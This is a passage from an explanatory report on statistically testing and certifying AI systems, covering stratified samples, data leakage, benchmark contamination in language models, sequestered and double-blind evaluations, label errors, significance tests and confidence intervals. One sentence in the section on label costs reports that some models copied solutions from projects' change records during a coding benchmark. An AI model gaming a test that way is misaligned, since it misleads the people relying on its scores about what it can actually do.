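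This gives 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 80 = 94.4 percent. If n is the number of parts tested in each colour, the variance of the result is

Var(p) = W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂

A third colour would add a third term to both formulas. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. Here it is 0.97 percentage points, compared with 1.15 for a simple random sample of 400 parts. For red parts alone, the standard error falls from about 4.5 points to 2.8, because the tester has 200 of them instead of about 80.

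Drawing extra red parts can also make the overall figure less precise. If the detector were equally good on both colours, the variance would be 36 percent higher than with a simple random sample. The weights also have to match each colour's true share of production. If red parts actually made up 30 percent of production, the overall accuracy would be 92.6 percent. To calculate recall, the share of real scratches that the detector finds, the tester needs each colour's share of the scratched parts, which may differ from its share of production.

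Company B, which wants to use the detector on its own machine, can put its own shares of red and blue parts into the formula. If 60 percent of its parts are red, it should expect an accuracy of 87.2 percent, provided its red and blue parts resemble those in the test. It could not calculate this from the overall score alone.

Nessler and colleagues allow testers to draw more cases from critical regions of a domain if they adapt the performance measure and can justify the change mathematically. For strata with known shares, the two formulas provide that justification.

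### How test data leaks

Data leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the training or design of the model. Duplicates are the simplest cause. If a photograph is in both the training and test data, the model can get it right in the test by memorising it during training. TÜV Austria's auditors have found data sets with many duplicates, and developers who had put images from one video into both the training and test data.

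The video images are a case of group leakage, in which the training and test data contain different items from the same source. A well-known example is a pneumonia detector from 2017, whose developers had 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients, or between three and four per patient on average. They assigned 80 percent of the images at random to training and 20 percent to validation. If a patient has four images and one of them is in the validation data, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training data is 1 − 0.2³, or 99 percent. The model memorised features of individual patients, which helped it predict their diagnoses. Schweighofer and colleagues report that the model did worse in later versions, when the developers took the patients into account in splitting the data. The remedy is to split by patient, or by video, instead of by image.

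A model can also learn to recognize where its data came from. Suppose a developer trains a model to identify birds by their calls and gets the recordings of each species from a different website. If one site compresses its files and another does not, the model may learn to tell the files apart by compression instead of by the calls. Test recordings from the same sites would not reveal the problem, because they would differ in compression in the same way.

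Target leakage occurs when the input contains a clue to the answer and that clue will be missing in real use. If inspectors mark scratched parts with chalk before someone photographs them, a model trained to detect scratches may learn to detect the chalk instead. A related mistake is to train a model on information that its users will not have, such as training a model to predict energy consumption from the number of people in a household when users will not have that number.

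Developers can also leak information while preparing the data. For example, they may adjust all photographs to their overall average brightness before splitting them, so that the test photographs affect the training photographs. Choosing features before the split can do more harm. Among 10,000 meaningless measurements, a few will agree by chance with the labels of the whole data set, including the test cases. A model that uses those few will do well in the test but fail on the next delivery of parts. Developers avoid both problems by splitting the data first, then using only the training data to calculate averages and choose features.

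When data have a time order, a random split lets a model learn from the future. Tuesday's share price, for example, is easier to predict if Wednesday's is in the training data. Developers therefore usually test such models on the most recent data.

Test data can also influence a system through its developers' choices. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of its detector on the same 400 test parts and keeps the best. If each version has a true accuracy of 90 percent and their errors are independent, the best one will score nearly 93 percent on average. Real versions share many of their errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows as the team tries more versions. Schweighofer and colleagues would not let developers inspect the test data at all.

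Auditors can look for leaks by training a model on one feature at a time and investigating any feature that gives very high accuracy by itself. They can also use methods that show which part of an image influenced a verdict, which might reveal the chalk mark. But leaks are often subtle, and a data set that passes these checks may still have one.

### Contamination in language models

AI researchers usually call it contamination when test data leak into a language model's training. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks are public. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four common routes. Training data may include the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Question-and-answer collections used in later training stages may contain similar items, and some developers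 deliberately add test items to raise their scores.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, by looking for semantic duplicates. These are training items that differ from a test item in wording but teach a model how to solve it. For example, one test task was to write a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different program that does the same.

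The team searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1 percent sample of the rest, about 260 gigabytes of text. A program retrieved the training items most similar to each test item, and another language model judged whether they were duplicates. The researchers checked its judgement by labelling 190 pairs themselves. They found semantic duplicates for 76 percent of the problems in CodeForces, a benchmark of competition programming, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The best standard filter would have removed only 6.5 percent of the duplicates. At least 49.5 percent of a third benchmark, ZebraLogic, was in the training data word for word. Olmo's developers have since fixed this error.

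To measure how much such duplicates raise scores, the team used MuSR, a reasoning benchmark that had no duplicates in the Olmo data they searched. They wrote four variants of each of 125 MuSR items and mixed these 500 variants into 10,000 training examples. Each item then had four duplicates per 10,000 examples, the rate they had estimated for MBPP. They trained three small models on this mixture and compared them with copies trained without the variants. On another 125 MuSR items, with no variants in the training data, the models trained on the mixture scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than the copies.

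The study shows that a realistic number of duplicates per item can have a large effect, and that standard filters miss most of them. But it doesn't justify subtracting 10 points from the scores of commercial models. The experiment used one benchmark and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Because the team duplicated all 125 items at once, the duplicates made up 5 percent of the training examples. For Olmo, part of the gap arose because the uncontaminated copy got worse during training.

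Because scores also rose on the other 125 items, a tester who published half of a benchmark and kept the other half secret would not have noticed this contamination. This would not matter for the scratch detector, because its developer is supposed to train on parts like those in the domain and the buyer only wants to know how it handles such parts. It matters when a benchmark is meant to measure a broader ability, such as reasoning, because practice on similar puzzles can raise the score much more than it improves the ability. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting results on a second benchmark from the same field. If a model improves only on the first, its developers may have trained it on similar items.

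OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) provides more direct evidence of contamination. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from public projects. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three reproduced the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only its identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

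### The dispute over fixed test sets

Nessler and colleagues call it a fallacy that a fixed test set, however carefully assembled, could serve for certification. They accept fixed benchmarks in research, where scientists compare training methods under identical conditions and often fix the training data too. But a commercial developer may build the training data in any way that improves the product, including adding particular cases by hand. If sales depend on a known set of test cases, nobody can rule out that information about them has influenced training. That doubt alone is a serious problem for a certificate, because its readers cannot check what happened during development.

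The main argument for fixed test sets is that they help buyers compare products. If two laboratories test two detectors on different samples, one detector may score higher only because its sample was easier. Using the same data and metrics removes this source of error, and a fixed set also saves the cost of collecting new cases for each product.

But a common test does not have to be permanent. A laboratory can draw 400 new parts, run both detectors on them and never use the parts again. When a third detector arrives a year later, the laboratory can draw a new sample following the same written instructions. This adds some chance error to the comparison with the older products, but the laboratory can calculate how much. For painted parts, where new cases are easy to obtain, Nessler and colleagues have the better argument. Where a specialist has to judge every case, or where cases are rare,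 testers will probably have to reuse their data and therefore keep it secret.

### Sequestered tests

Sequestered data are test data that a neutral organisation keeps to itself. Developers submit their models, and the organisation runs them and releases only the results. This is a compromise that allows all the models to be tested on the same data without letting developers study it beforehand.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme keeps its test data away from the models. Its road map of 24 July 2026 describes two voluntary ways to take part (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit an original data set that others cannot access, together with a meaningful task, and learn how well leading models perform it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST publishes the scores and their uncertainty on a leaderboard that names each model.

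The first three tests are for models that take images and text as input and produce text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. Another 10,000 trials concern variants in the human genome, and 3,000 test whether models can recognise public safety events in images. Each test has its own metric. The programme started with results from a single model, and the evaluation period opened in August 2026, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST wants to expand the programme to hundreds of tasks in later phases.

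NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on these few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data, and that NIST does not endorse products. The test data is also secret only if its providers have never published or shared it elsewhere. Developers learn a little about the test from each score, so a company that could submit 20 versions might benefit in the same way as the team with its 400 parts. A test organisation can reduce this risk by limiting submissions and replacing the data from time to time.

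Some developers will not share their model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because competitors could copy them. The tester then has to send the questions to the developer's computers, where the developer might read them. Testers have usually relied on contracts and promises not to store the questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a technical alternative that Google DeepMind tried with outside partners. The model runs on the questions inside an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose protection both sides can verify cryptographically.

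In the pilot, the outside evaluator AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the weights, and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers. OpenMined makes the software that coordinated the tests. The enclaves ran in Google's own cloud, so an outsider has to trust that the technology works as described. If it does, a testing organisation could reuse expensive questions without showing them to the companies it tests, though it would still not know whether a model had trained on similar questions.

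### The cost of correct answers

A test case needs a label, which is the correct answer that the tester compares with the system's output. Labels can cost more than the data. If 2 percent of the parts are scratched, inspectors have to look at about 20,000 parts to find 400 scratched ones. At 30 seconds each, this takes 167 hours of work, or twice that if two people inspect every part.

A small rate of labelling errors can ruin a test for something rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 parts are scratched, and the inspectors find every scratch but wrongly label 1 percent of the intact parts as scratched. About 30 parts are then labelled "scratched", of which about 10 are intact. A perfect detector would flag only the 20 scratched parts, so its measured recall would be about 67 percent, far below the required 99.

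In this example, a second inspector could correct the errors by checking only the 30 parts labelled as scratched. Checking only the parts where the label and the detector disagree is riskier. It corrects labels that wrongly count against the detector but leaves those that wrongly count in its favour, so the score can end up too high.

Labels can take a lot of expert labour, as OpenAI's work on SWE-bench Verified shows. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three on each, and kept 500. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138. Most of the faulty problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the task had never mentioned.

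OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its model struggled with them, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks make up about 16 percent of the 500, and the unaudited tasks may include more. An audit of failures is also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test for its models' failures, but it published examples that others can check.

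OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, which they could read during the test. Hiding test data from a model during training is therefore not enough if the model can find the answers during the test.

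### When simulated data can stand in

Testers may want to simulate real cases that are too rare, dangerous or private to collect in large numbers. Nessler and colleagues allow synthetic samples for part of a test, again only if a precise mathematical argument supports them in the individual application. It is not enough for the samples to look realistic, because a detector may react to details that people do not notice.

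A tester can estimate accuracy by combining many simulated cases with a few real ones. Suppose the scratch detector correctly judges 96 percent of 10,000 simulated parts. The tester also draws 200 real parts at random from production, recreates each in the simulator and compares the detector's verdicts on the two versions. In 10 pairs the detector is right about the simulated part but wrong about the real one, and in 2 pairs it is the other way round. The simulation therefore overstates accuracy by (10 − 2) / 200, or 4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 92 percent. This correction works only if the recreated parts are typical of the 10,000 simulated ones.

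In this example, adding the simulation only reduces the standard error from 1.9 points, for the 200 real parts alone, to about 1.7. If the verdicts had differed in only 3 pairs, all in the same direction, the standard error would have been about 0.9. A simulator can replace many real cases only if the detector makes nearly the same mistakes on simulated parts as on real ones, and the tester needs real parts to find out whether it does.

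Simulated data can leak as well. If the developer trained the detector with the same simulator, the detector may have learned the simulator's peculiarities and do better on simulated parts than on real ones. The comparison with real parts can reveal this, but the tester cannot make it for events that have no real examples. Simulating such events may still expose faults that the developer can fix, but it cannot support a failure rate on a certificate.

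## Deciding from the results whether a requirement is met

Suppose the customer requires the scratch detector to be more than 90 percent accurate. Testers draw 100 painted parts at random, keep them away from the developers, and find that the detector classifies 94 of them correctly. With another 100 parts, it might have classified 90 correctly, or 97. A detector that does not meet the requirement will sometimes score 94 by luck, so the testers need a rule, fixed before the test, that limits how often such a detector passes.

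### Ruling out a lucky score

The requirement is about the detector's true accuracy a, the share of all parts in the application domain that it would judge correctly. Nobody can observe a directly. The tester therefore starts by assuming that the detector is not good enough, which statisticians call the null hypothesis (H₀), and passes the detector only if the results are hard to reconcile with that assumption. The alternative hypothesis (H₁) is that the detector is good enough:

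H₀: a ≤ 0.90

H₁: a > 0.90

Schweighofer and colleagues explain the test in the same way, but the formula in their white paper puts the observed accuracy into the null hypothesis. This must be a mistake, because comparing two known numbers, 0.94 and 0.90, doesn't require a statistical test.

The tester can make two kinds of error. A Type I error is passing a detector that does not meet the requirement. The significance level α is the highest probability of this error that the tester accepts, usually 5 percent. A Type II error is failing a detector that does meet the requirement. For a given sample size, lowering the risk of one error raises the risk of the other, but a larger sample can lower both.

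To apply the 5 percent limit, the tester calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the true accuracy were exactly 0.90. For 94 correct verdicts out of 100, this is

p = Σ C(100, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 94 to k = 100

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of 100. The result is 0.117. A detector with an accuracy of only 90 percent would do this well in nearly 12 of 100 such tests, so the tester cannot rule out luck, and the detector does not pass. If it judges 188 of 200 parts correctly, the observed accuracy is again 94 percent, but the p-value falls to 0.032 and the detector passes. The pass mark is 96 correct verdicts in the smaller test and 188 in the larger one.

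A confidence interval is an easier-to-read form of the same calculation. It contains every true accuracy that the test could not rule out. In TÜV Austria's example, the interval runs from 88.5 to 100 percent for 100 parts and from 90.4 to 100 percent for 200. The detector passes if the whole interval lies above 90 percent. A method for calculating 95 percent intervals is sound if its coverage, the share of its intervals that contain the true value over many tests, is about 95 percent.

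The choice of null hypothesis puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. A tester who instead assumed that detectors meet the requirement, and failed only those clearly below 90 percent, would pass one that judged 85 of 100 parts correctly. With ten parts, seven correct verdicts would be enough to pass, so manufacturers would benefit from small tests.

The probability that a detector with a p-value of 0.032 is inadequate depends partly on how many inadequate systems manufacturers submit, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to read the p-value as that probability. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 systems, and that 5 percent of the inadequate ones and 80 percent of the good ones pass. If 100 are inadequate, 5 of them pass along with 720 good ones, so fewer than 1 percent of the systems that pass are inadequate. If 900 are inadequate, 45 of them pass along with 80 good ones, and the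 share rises to 36 percent.

### How many cases a good system needs

The power of a test is the probability that a system which meets the requirement will pass. If the detector's true accuracy is 94 percent, it has only about a 28 percent chance of passing a test with 100 parts, and about 58 percent with 200. To find a sufficient number in advance, testers can use a formula that approximates the spread of possible scores with a bell curve (the normal distribution):

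n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the required accuracy and p₁ is the accuracy the developer expects. For a significance level of 5 percent, z_α is 1.645, and for a power of 80 percent, z_β is 0.842. With p₀ = 0.90 and p₁ = 0.94, the formula gives about 300 parts.

The number of parts needed depends heavily on how far the system exceeds the requirement. A detector with a true accuracy of 96 percent needs about 120 parts for the same chance of passing, while one with 92 percent needs about 1,300. A developer who expects to exceed the requirement only slightly may find it cheaper to improve the detector than to run the larger test. TÜV Austria's auditors report that test sets too small for a confident conclusion are a typical mistake.

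The tester should fix the number of cases before starting. If a manufacturer can keep testing more parts after each disappointing result and stop as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, each new test adds another chance of passing by luck, and the probability of wrongly concluding that the requirement is met is no longer limited to 5 percent.

### When failures are rare

The scratch detector also has to find at least 99 percent of scratched parts. Suppose it finds every scratched part in the test. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent cases would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below p, the tester needs enough cases to bring this probability down to 5 percent:

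(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n is roughly 3/p

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed if none fails |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Showing that the detector meets the 99 percent requirement therefore takes at least 299 scratched parts, or 15 days of production at 20 scratched parts a day. Only four of those 20 are red, so showing the same for red parts takes 75 days. If the detector misses one scratch, the test needs 473 parts instead of 299. Even a detector that misses only one scratch in 200, half the permitted rate, has just a 22 percent chance of catching all 299.

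Showing that a system fails no more than once in a million cases requires about 3 million cases without a failure. A line that produces 1,000 parts a day would need more than eight years to produce that many. If the developer updated the model during that time, the count would start again. The cases also have to be independent, and 3 million pictures taken by a few cameras over a few days would not be.

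A random test alone therefore cannot normally support the claim that a safety-critical model fails less than once in a million uses. It can support a claim such as "less than once in 1,000", and the manufacturer then has to show that the rest of the system makes this acceptable. For example, a machine might have a camera that recognises hands and a light barrier that stops the machine when the camera misses one. If each device fails once in 1,000 times and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. Testing each device on about 3,000 cases would provide much of the evidence needed for this figure.

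It is hard to prove that the camera and the barrier fail independently, since dust might block both at once. To test directly whether the barrier catches 999 of 1,000 hands that the camera misses, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 such misses, and collecting those would again take about 3 million test cases. The manufacturer therefore has to argue for independence on engineering grounds, for instance by showing that the two devices work on different physical principles. If nobody can make that argument, it is safer to restrict the system's use enough that a failure rate testers can establish is acceptable.

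Scoring errors further limit which failure rates a test can rule out. If a language model checks a chatbot's answers and misses half of all failures, 3,000 answers without a reported failure rule out only failure rates of 1 in 500 or higher. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues on correcting for an imperfect AI judge when certifying that a failure rate is below a limit.

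### Several requirements at once

Suppose a certificate lists ten requirements, each with its own test, and a system narrowly misses all ten. If the tests are independent and each has a 5 percent chance of a wrong pass, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the ten tests then uses a level of 0.5 percent, and the family-wise error rate is at most 5 percent, even if the tests are not independent. The correction requires a larger sample. Showing an accuracy above 90 percent with the same 80 percent power would take about 590 parts instead of 300 for a detector with a true accuracy of 94 percent. With only two requirements, the level for each test falls to 2.5 percent, and 188 correct verdicts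 out of 200 no longer pass. The Holm correction is somewhat less strict because it compares only the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni level and the others, in ascending order, with progressively higher levels.

Schweighofer and colleagues want tests to confirm all minimum performance requirements at a chosen family-wise error level. Whether this is necessary depends on what the certificate claims. If a system must pass ten tests, one for each requirement and each at the 5 percent significance level, a system that misses one requirement can only be certified if it passes that test by chance. The probability of this is at most 5 percent, even without a correction for multiple testing. The greater danger is then that good systems fail. If each test has a power of 80 percent and the tests are independent, a system that meets all ten requirements has only an 11 percent chance of passing all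 ten tests.

The correction is needed when readers may rely on each listed result separately, or when one success among several attempts is enough. A manufacturer who submits the same inadequate detector ten times, with new parts each time, has up to a 40 percent chance of eventually passing. A laboratory should therefore ask about earlier failed tests and take them into account.

### Margins of error for language models

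The same methods work for a language model if the tester draws first prompts at random from a defined use, collects one answer to each, and marks it right or wrong. Most evaluations of language models instead use benchmarks, and their developers long published the scores without any margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed treating benchmark questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Miller, who works at Anthropic, called for a standard error with every score. For n questions marked right or wrong, with a share s of correct answers, it is

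SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve.

The approximation is unreliable when there are few results. If a model answers all 20 questions of a small benchmark correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100 to 100 percent, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to be perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time.

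Better methods are easy to use. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, starts at 84 percent. So does a Bayesian interval that treats every accuracy as equally plausible before the test. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, starts at 83 percent. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the first two because the Clopper-Pearson interval tends to be wider than necessary. For a certificate, though, the Clopper-Pearson interval seems the better choice, because its coverage never falls below the stated level, whatever the true accuracy, while the coverage of the other two can. The binomial test in TÜV Austria's example uses the same exact probabilities.

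No formula can make up for a lack of data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes an evaluation software package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. Even a perfect score on 28 randomly chosen questions would not show that a system's accuracy is above 90 percent at the 5 percent significance level.

### What a benchmark score refers to

A margin of error is only meaningful if the reader knows which quantity it applies to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) addresses this problem by distinguishing two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all questions that could have been in the benchmark, including those that nobody has written yet.

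If a model takes a 30-question exam many times and always gets the same 27 right, its benchmark accuracy is 90 percent, with no uncertainty, because another run would give the same score. But it might fail five of 30 new questions of the same kind. If the original 30 are a random sample of such questions, the Wilson interval for generalized accuracy runs from 74 to 97 percent.

Benchmark accuracy is the measure to use when checking whether an update changed a model's answers to a fixed list of questions. A buyer usually needs generalized accuracy, because customers will ask questions that are not in the benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy still covers only questions like those in the benchmark.

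### Running the same questions again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem in one run and fail in the next. Many evaluators therefore run each question several times. With N questions and R runs of each, the variance of the score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is

Var = (σ_b² + μ_w/R) / N

The term σ_b² measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and μ_w measures how much its results vary between runs on the same question. More runs reduce only the part of the variance that comes from μ_w. The variance of benchmark accuracy does not include σ_b² and equals μ_w/(NR).

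In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, with two different prompts and five runs for each, and an automatic judge checked the resulting 15,840 programs. Treating the five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for generalized accuracy (accuracy on problems of this kind), because there were only 99 different problems. The same interval was about twice as wide as necessary for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on these 99 problems). In about 80 percent of cases, a model either solved a problem in all five runs or failed in all five, so another round would hardly have changed the score.

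Repetition also helped less in the programming test than in Miller's theoretical example. In that example, with chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, unlimited repetition would make the interval 42 percent narrower. In the programming test, the gain was at most 14 percent for the median model and 23 percent for the model that gained most. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs in a pilot to measure the two parts of the variance, then spending the remaining money on new problems. They used one benchmark and a low temperature (randomness setting), so repetition may help more elsewhere.

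Treating reruns as new evidence can also produce misleadingly small p-values. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) mentions a 30-question mathematics benchmark that one testing firm ran ten times. If a model gave the same answers each time, the reruns would add no information, but a test that counted them as independent could reach any level of significance with enough reruns.

Lowering the temperature to zero removes most of the variation between runs, but Miller advises against doing so just to narrow the confidence interval. The tester would then measure the model at a setting that users may not have. In one of Miller's examples, the change also triples the variance between questions, because the model now always gets a question right if it used to do so 60 percent of the time, and always gets it wrong if it used to be right 40 percent of the time.

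### Questions from the same source

Benchmark questions are often related. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller accounts for this with the clustered standard error, which includes how strongly the results within each passage vary together. For an Anthropic model on DROP, this correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

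The precision of a test score can depend more on how many sources the questions come from than on how many questions there are. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small model on mathematics problems that a program had generated from templates by changing names and numbers. Each test had 100 problems. Qiu drew 1,000 tests with problems from 100 templates and another 1,000 with ten variants of each of ten templates. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten. The ordinary 95 percent confidence interval was equally wide in both cases, but with ten templates it contained the true score only about half the time.

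With so few sources, even methods that take the grouping into account fall short. Resampling whole templates, a common alternative to Miller's formula, raised coverage to only 85 percent in the test with ten templates. Qiu achieved coverage between 93 and 98 percent by estimating the correlation from separate pilot data and widening the ordinary interval accordingly. This correction worked less well for another common measure, whether a model solves a problem at least once in 16 attempts. Planning the test with many sources from the start is more reliable.

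### Comparing models on the same questions

A buyer may want to know which of two models is better, rather than whether one meets a fixed requirement. If both answer the same questions, the tester should compare them question by question. Suppose model A answers 820 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 800. If the tester treats the results as two separate samples, the difference is 2 points with a margin of 3.4 points either way, so the models might be equally good. But suppose exactly one model is right on only 60 of the questions, A on 40 and B on 20. In a question-by-question comparison, the margin shrinks to 1.5 points and A is significantly better. The margin is smaller because questions that both models get right or both get wrong no longer add to the uncertainty.

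Miller also gives a formula for planning such comparisons. Under plausible assumptions, detecting a true difference of 3 points with 80 percent power takes about 969 independent questions. Many specialised benchmarks are much smaller, so a small lead on one of them is weak evidence that the leading model is better.

Ranking many models brings back the problem of multiple tests. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models, which form six pairs. Without a correction, at least one pair appeared to differ in 19 percent of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4 percent. In a real comparison of six models on 1,497 questions, five of 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three afterwards.

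Published rankings have the same problem. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) re-examined a ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction for multiple tests. In the programming test by Zhou and colleagues, 12 of the 15 gaps between neighbours were not significant even without this correction. A testing organisation that publishes a ranking should therefore show which places the data can distinguish.

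### A model of ability and difficulty

NIST's report recommends considering a method that other sciences have long used, the generalized linear mixed model. It describes each answer as the result of a language model's ability and a question's difficulty. Let Y be 1 if language model j answers question i correctly in run r, and 0 otherwise. In a simple standard form, the statistical model is

Y_ijr ~ Bernoulli(p_ij)

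log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = θ_j − b_i

b_i ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The first line means that the answer is correct with probability p_ij, like the toss of a weighted coin. In the second line, θ_j is the ability of the language model and b_i is the difficulty of the question. The logarithm converts the probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, to a scale without limits, so that it can equal ability minus difficulty. The third line assumes that the difficulties of all possible questions follow a bell curve with variance σ². "Mixed" means that the model combines abilities, which are fixed but unknown, with difficulties drawn at random from a population.

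A language model with an ability of 2 answers a question of average difficulty (b = 0) correctly 88 percent of the time. It answers a harder question (b = 1) correctly 73 percent of the time and an easier one (b = −1) 95 percent of the time. To get generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages these probabilities over the whole bell curve of question difficulties. If σ is 1, the average is about 84 percent, which is lower than 88 because hard questions reduce the chance of success more than easy ones raise it.

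Evaluators can adapt the formula to other groupings. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) gives each template of mathematics problems its own difficulty. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 scientific papers and includes a random effect for each paper.

Keller and colleagues tried the approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, which contains difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology; BIG-Bench Hard, which contains a variety of reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, which contains questions in several languages. They compared the mixed model with simple averages, both in simulations and on the real answers. On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy but intervals of different widths. The simple average with a standard error based only on the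 number of questions gave the widest intervals. Using several runs per question narrowed the intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave intervals that were much too wide.

The mixed model also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 language models than the physics and biology questions. It showed too that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models. Different things may be difficult for people and language models, or the labels may be wrong.

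A group of models averaged about 83 percent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent from run to run on each question, but their performance varied more from question to question. An average score would hide this difference, although a developer would probably handle unreliable answers differently from a particular kind of question that the models always get wrong.

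### Should a mixed model decide a pass?

The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. The version above assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve and that a question that is harder for one language model is equally harder for all the others. Either assumption may be wrong. Questions that have leaked into one language model's training data will be easy for that model only. In the programming test, a language model usually solved a problem every time or never, and a bell curve may fit such data badly. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions, and that doing so may reveal flaws in a benchmark. The favourable results for interval width hold when the evaluator has specified the statistical model well.

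Mandujano Reyes, who used a related model without the logarithmic scale, describes how easy it is to specify such a model incorrectly. The first version accounted for each question's subject but not for the individual question, and it gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two AI models. Adding the missing term reduced this to 0.0130. In a separate simulation where questions from the same group were related, a mixed model estimated that they were unrelated. Miller's formula for clustered errors makes no assumption about the form of the relationship, and Mandujano Reyes suggests comparing its results with those of the mixed model.

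The choice of method can also decide a close case. In the comparison of six language models, one pair differed significantly in a corrected question-by-question test but not in the mixed model, where the p-value was 0.0034 and the limit was 0.0033. Both methods were defensible, so an evaluator free to choose between them after seeing the results could also choose whether the difference counted as significant.

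For research, and for finding out why a language model fails, the mixed model's advantages outweigh its extra assumptions. Those assumptions are riskier in certification, because an interval that is too narrow can let an inadequate system pass. The exact binomial test needs only independent, randomly drawn cases with correct marks, and an auditor can check how the tester obtained them. A laboratory that wants to use a mixed model should specify it in full before the test, check on simulated data that its intervals have the stated coverage, and publish the exact binomial result as well. If only the mixed model's interval lies above the requirement, the pass depends on the model's assumptions, and the manufacturer can pay for more test questions to settle whether the system meets the requirement.

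## Testing under unusual conditions, under attack and after release

The statistical test of the scratch detector covers parts like those in its application domain. After the test, the factory may buy a new camera, somebody may tamper with the parts, or the paint may change. A random sample from the domain contains few or no such cases, so testers have to check robustness separately. Robustness is the degree to which performance holds under such changes.

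### How far performance can fall

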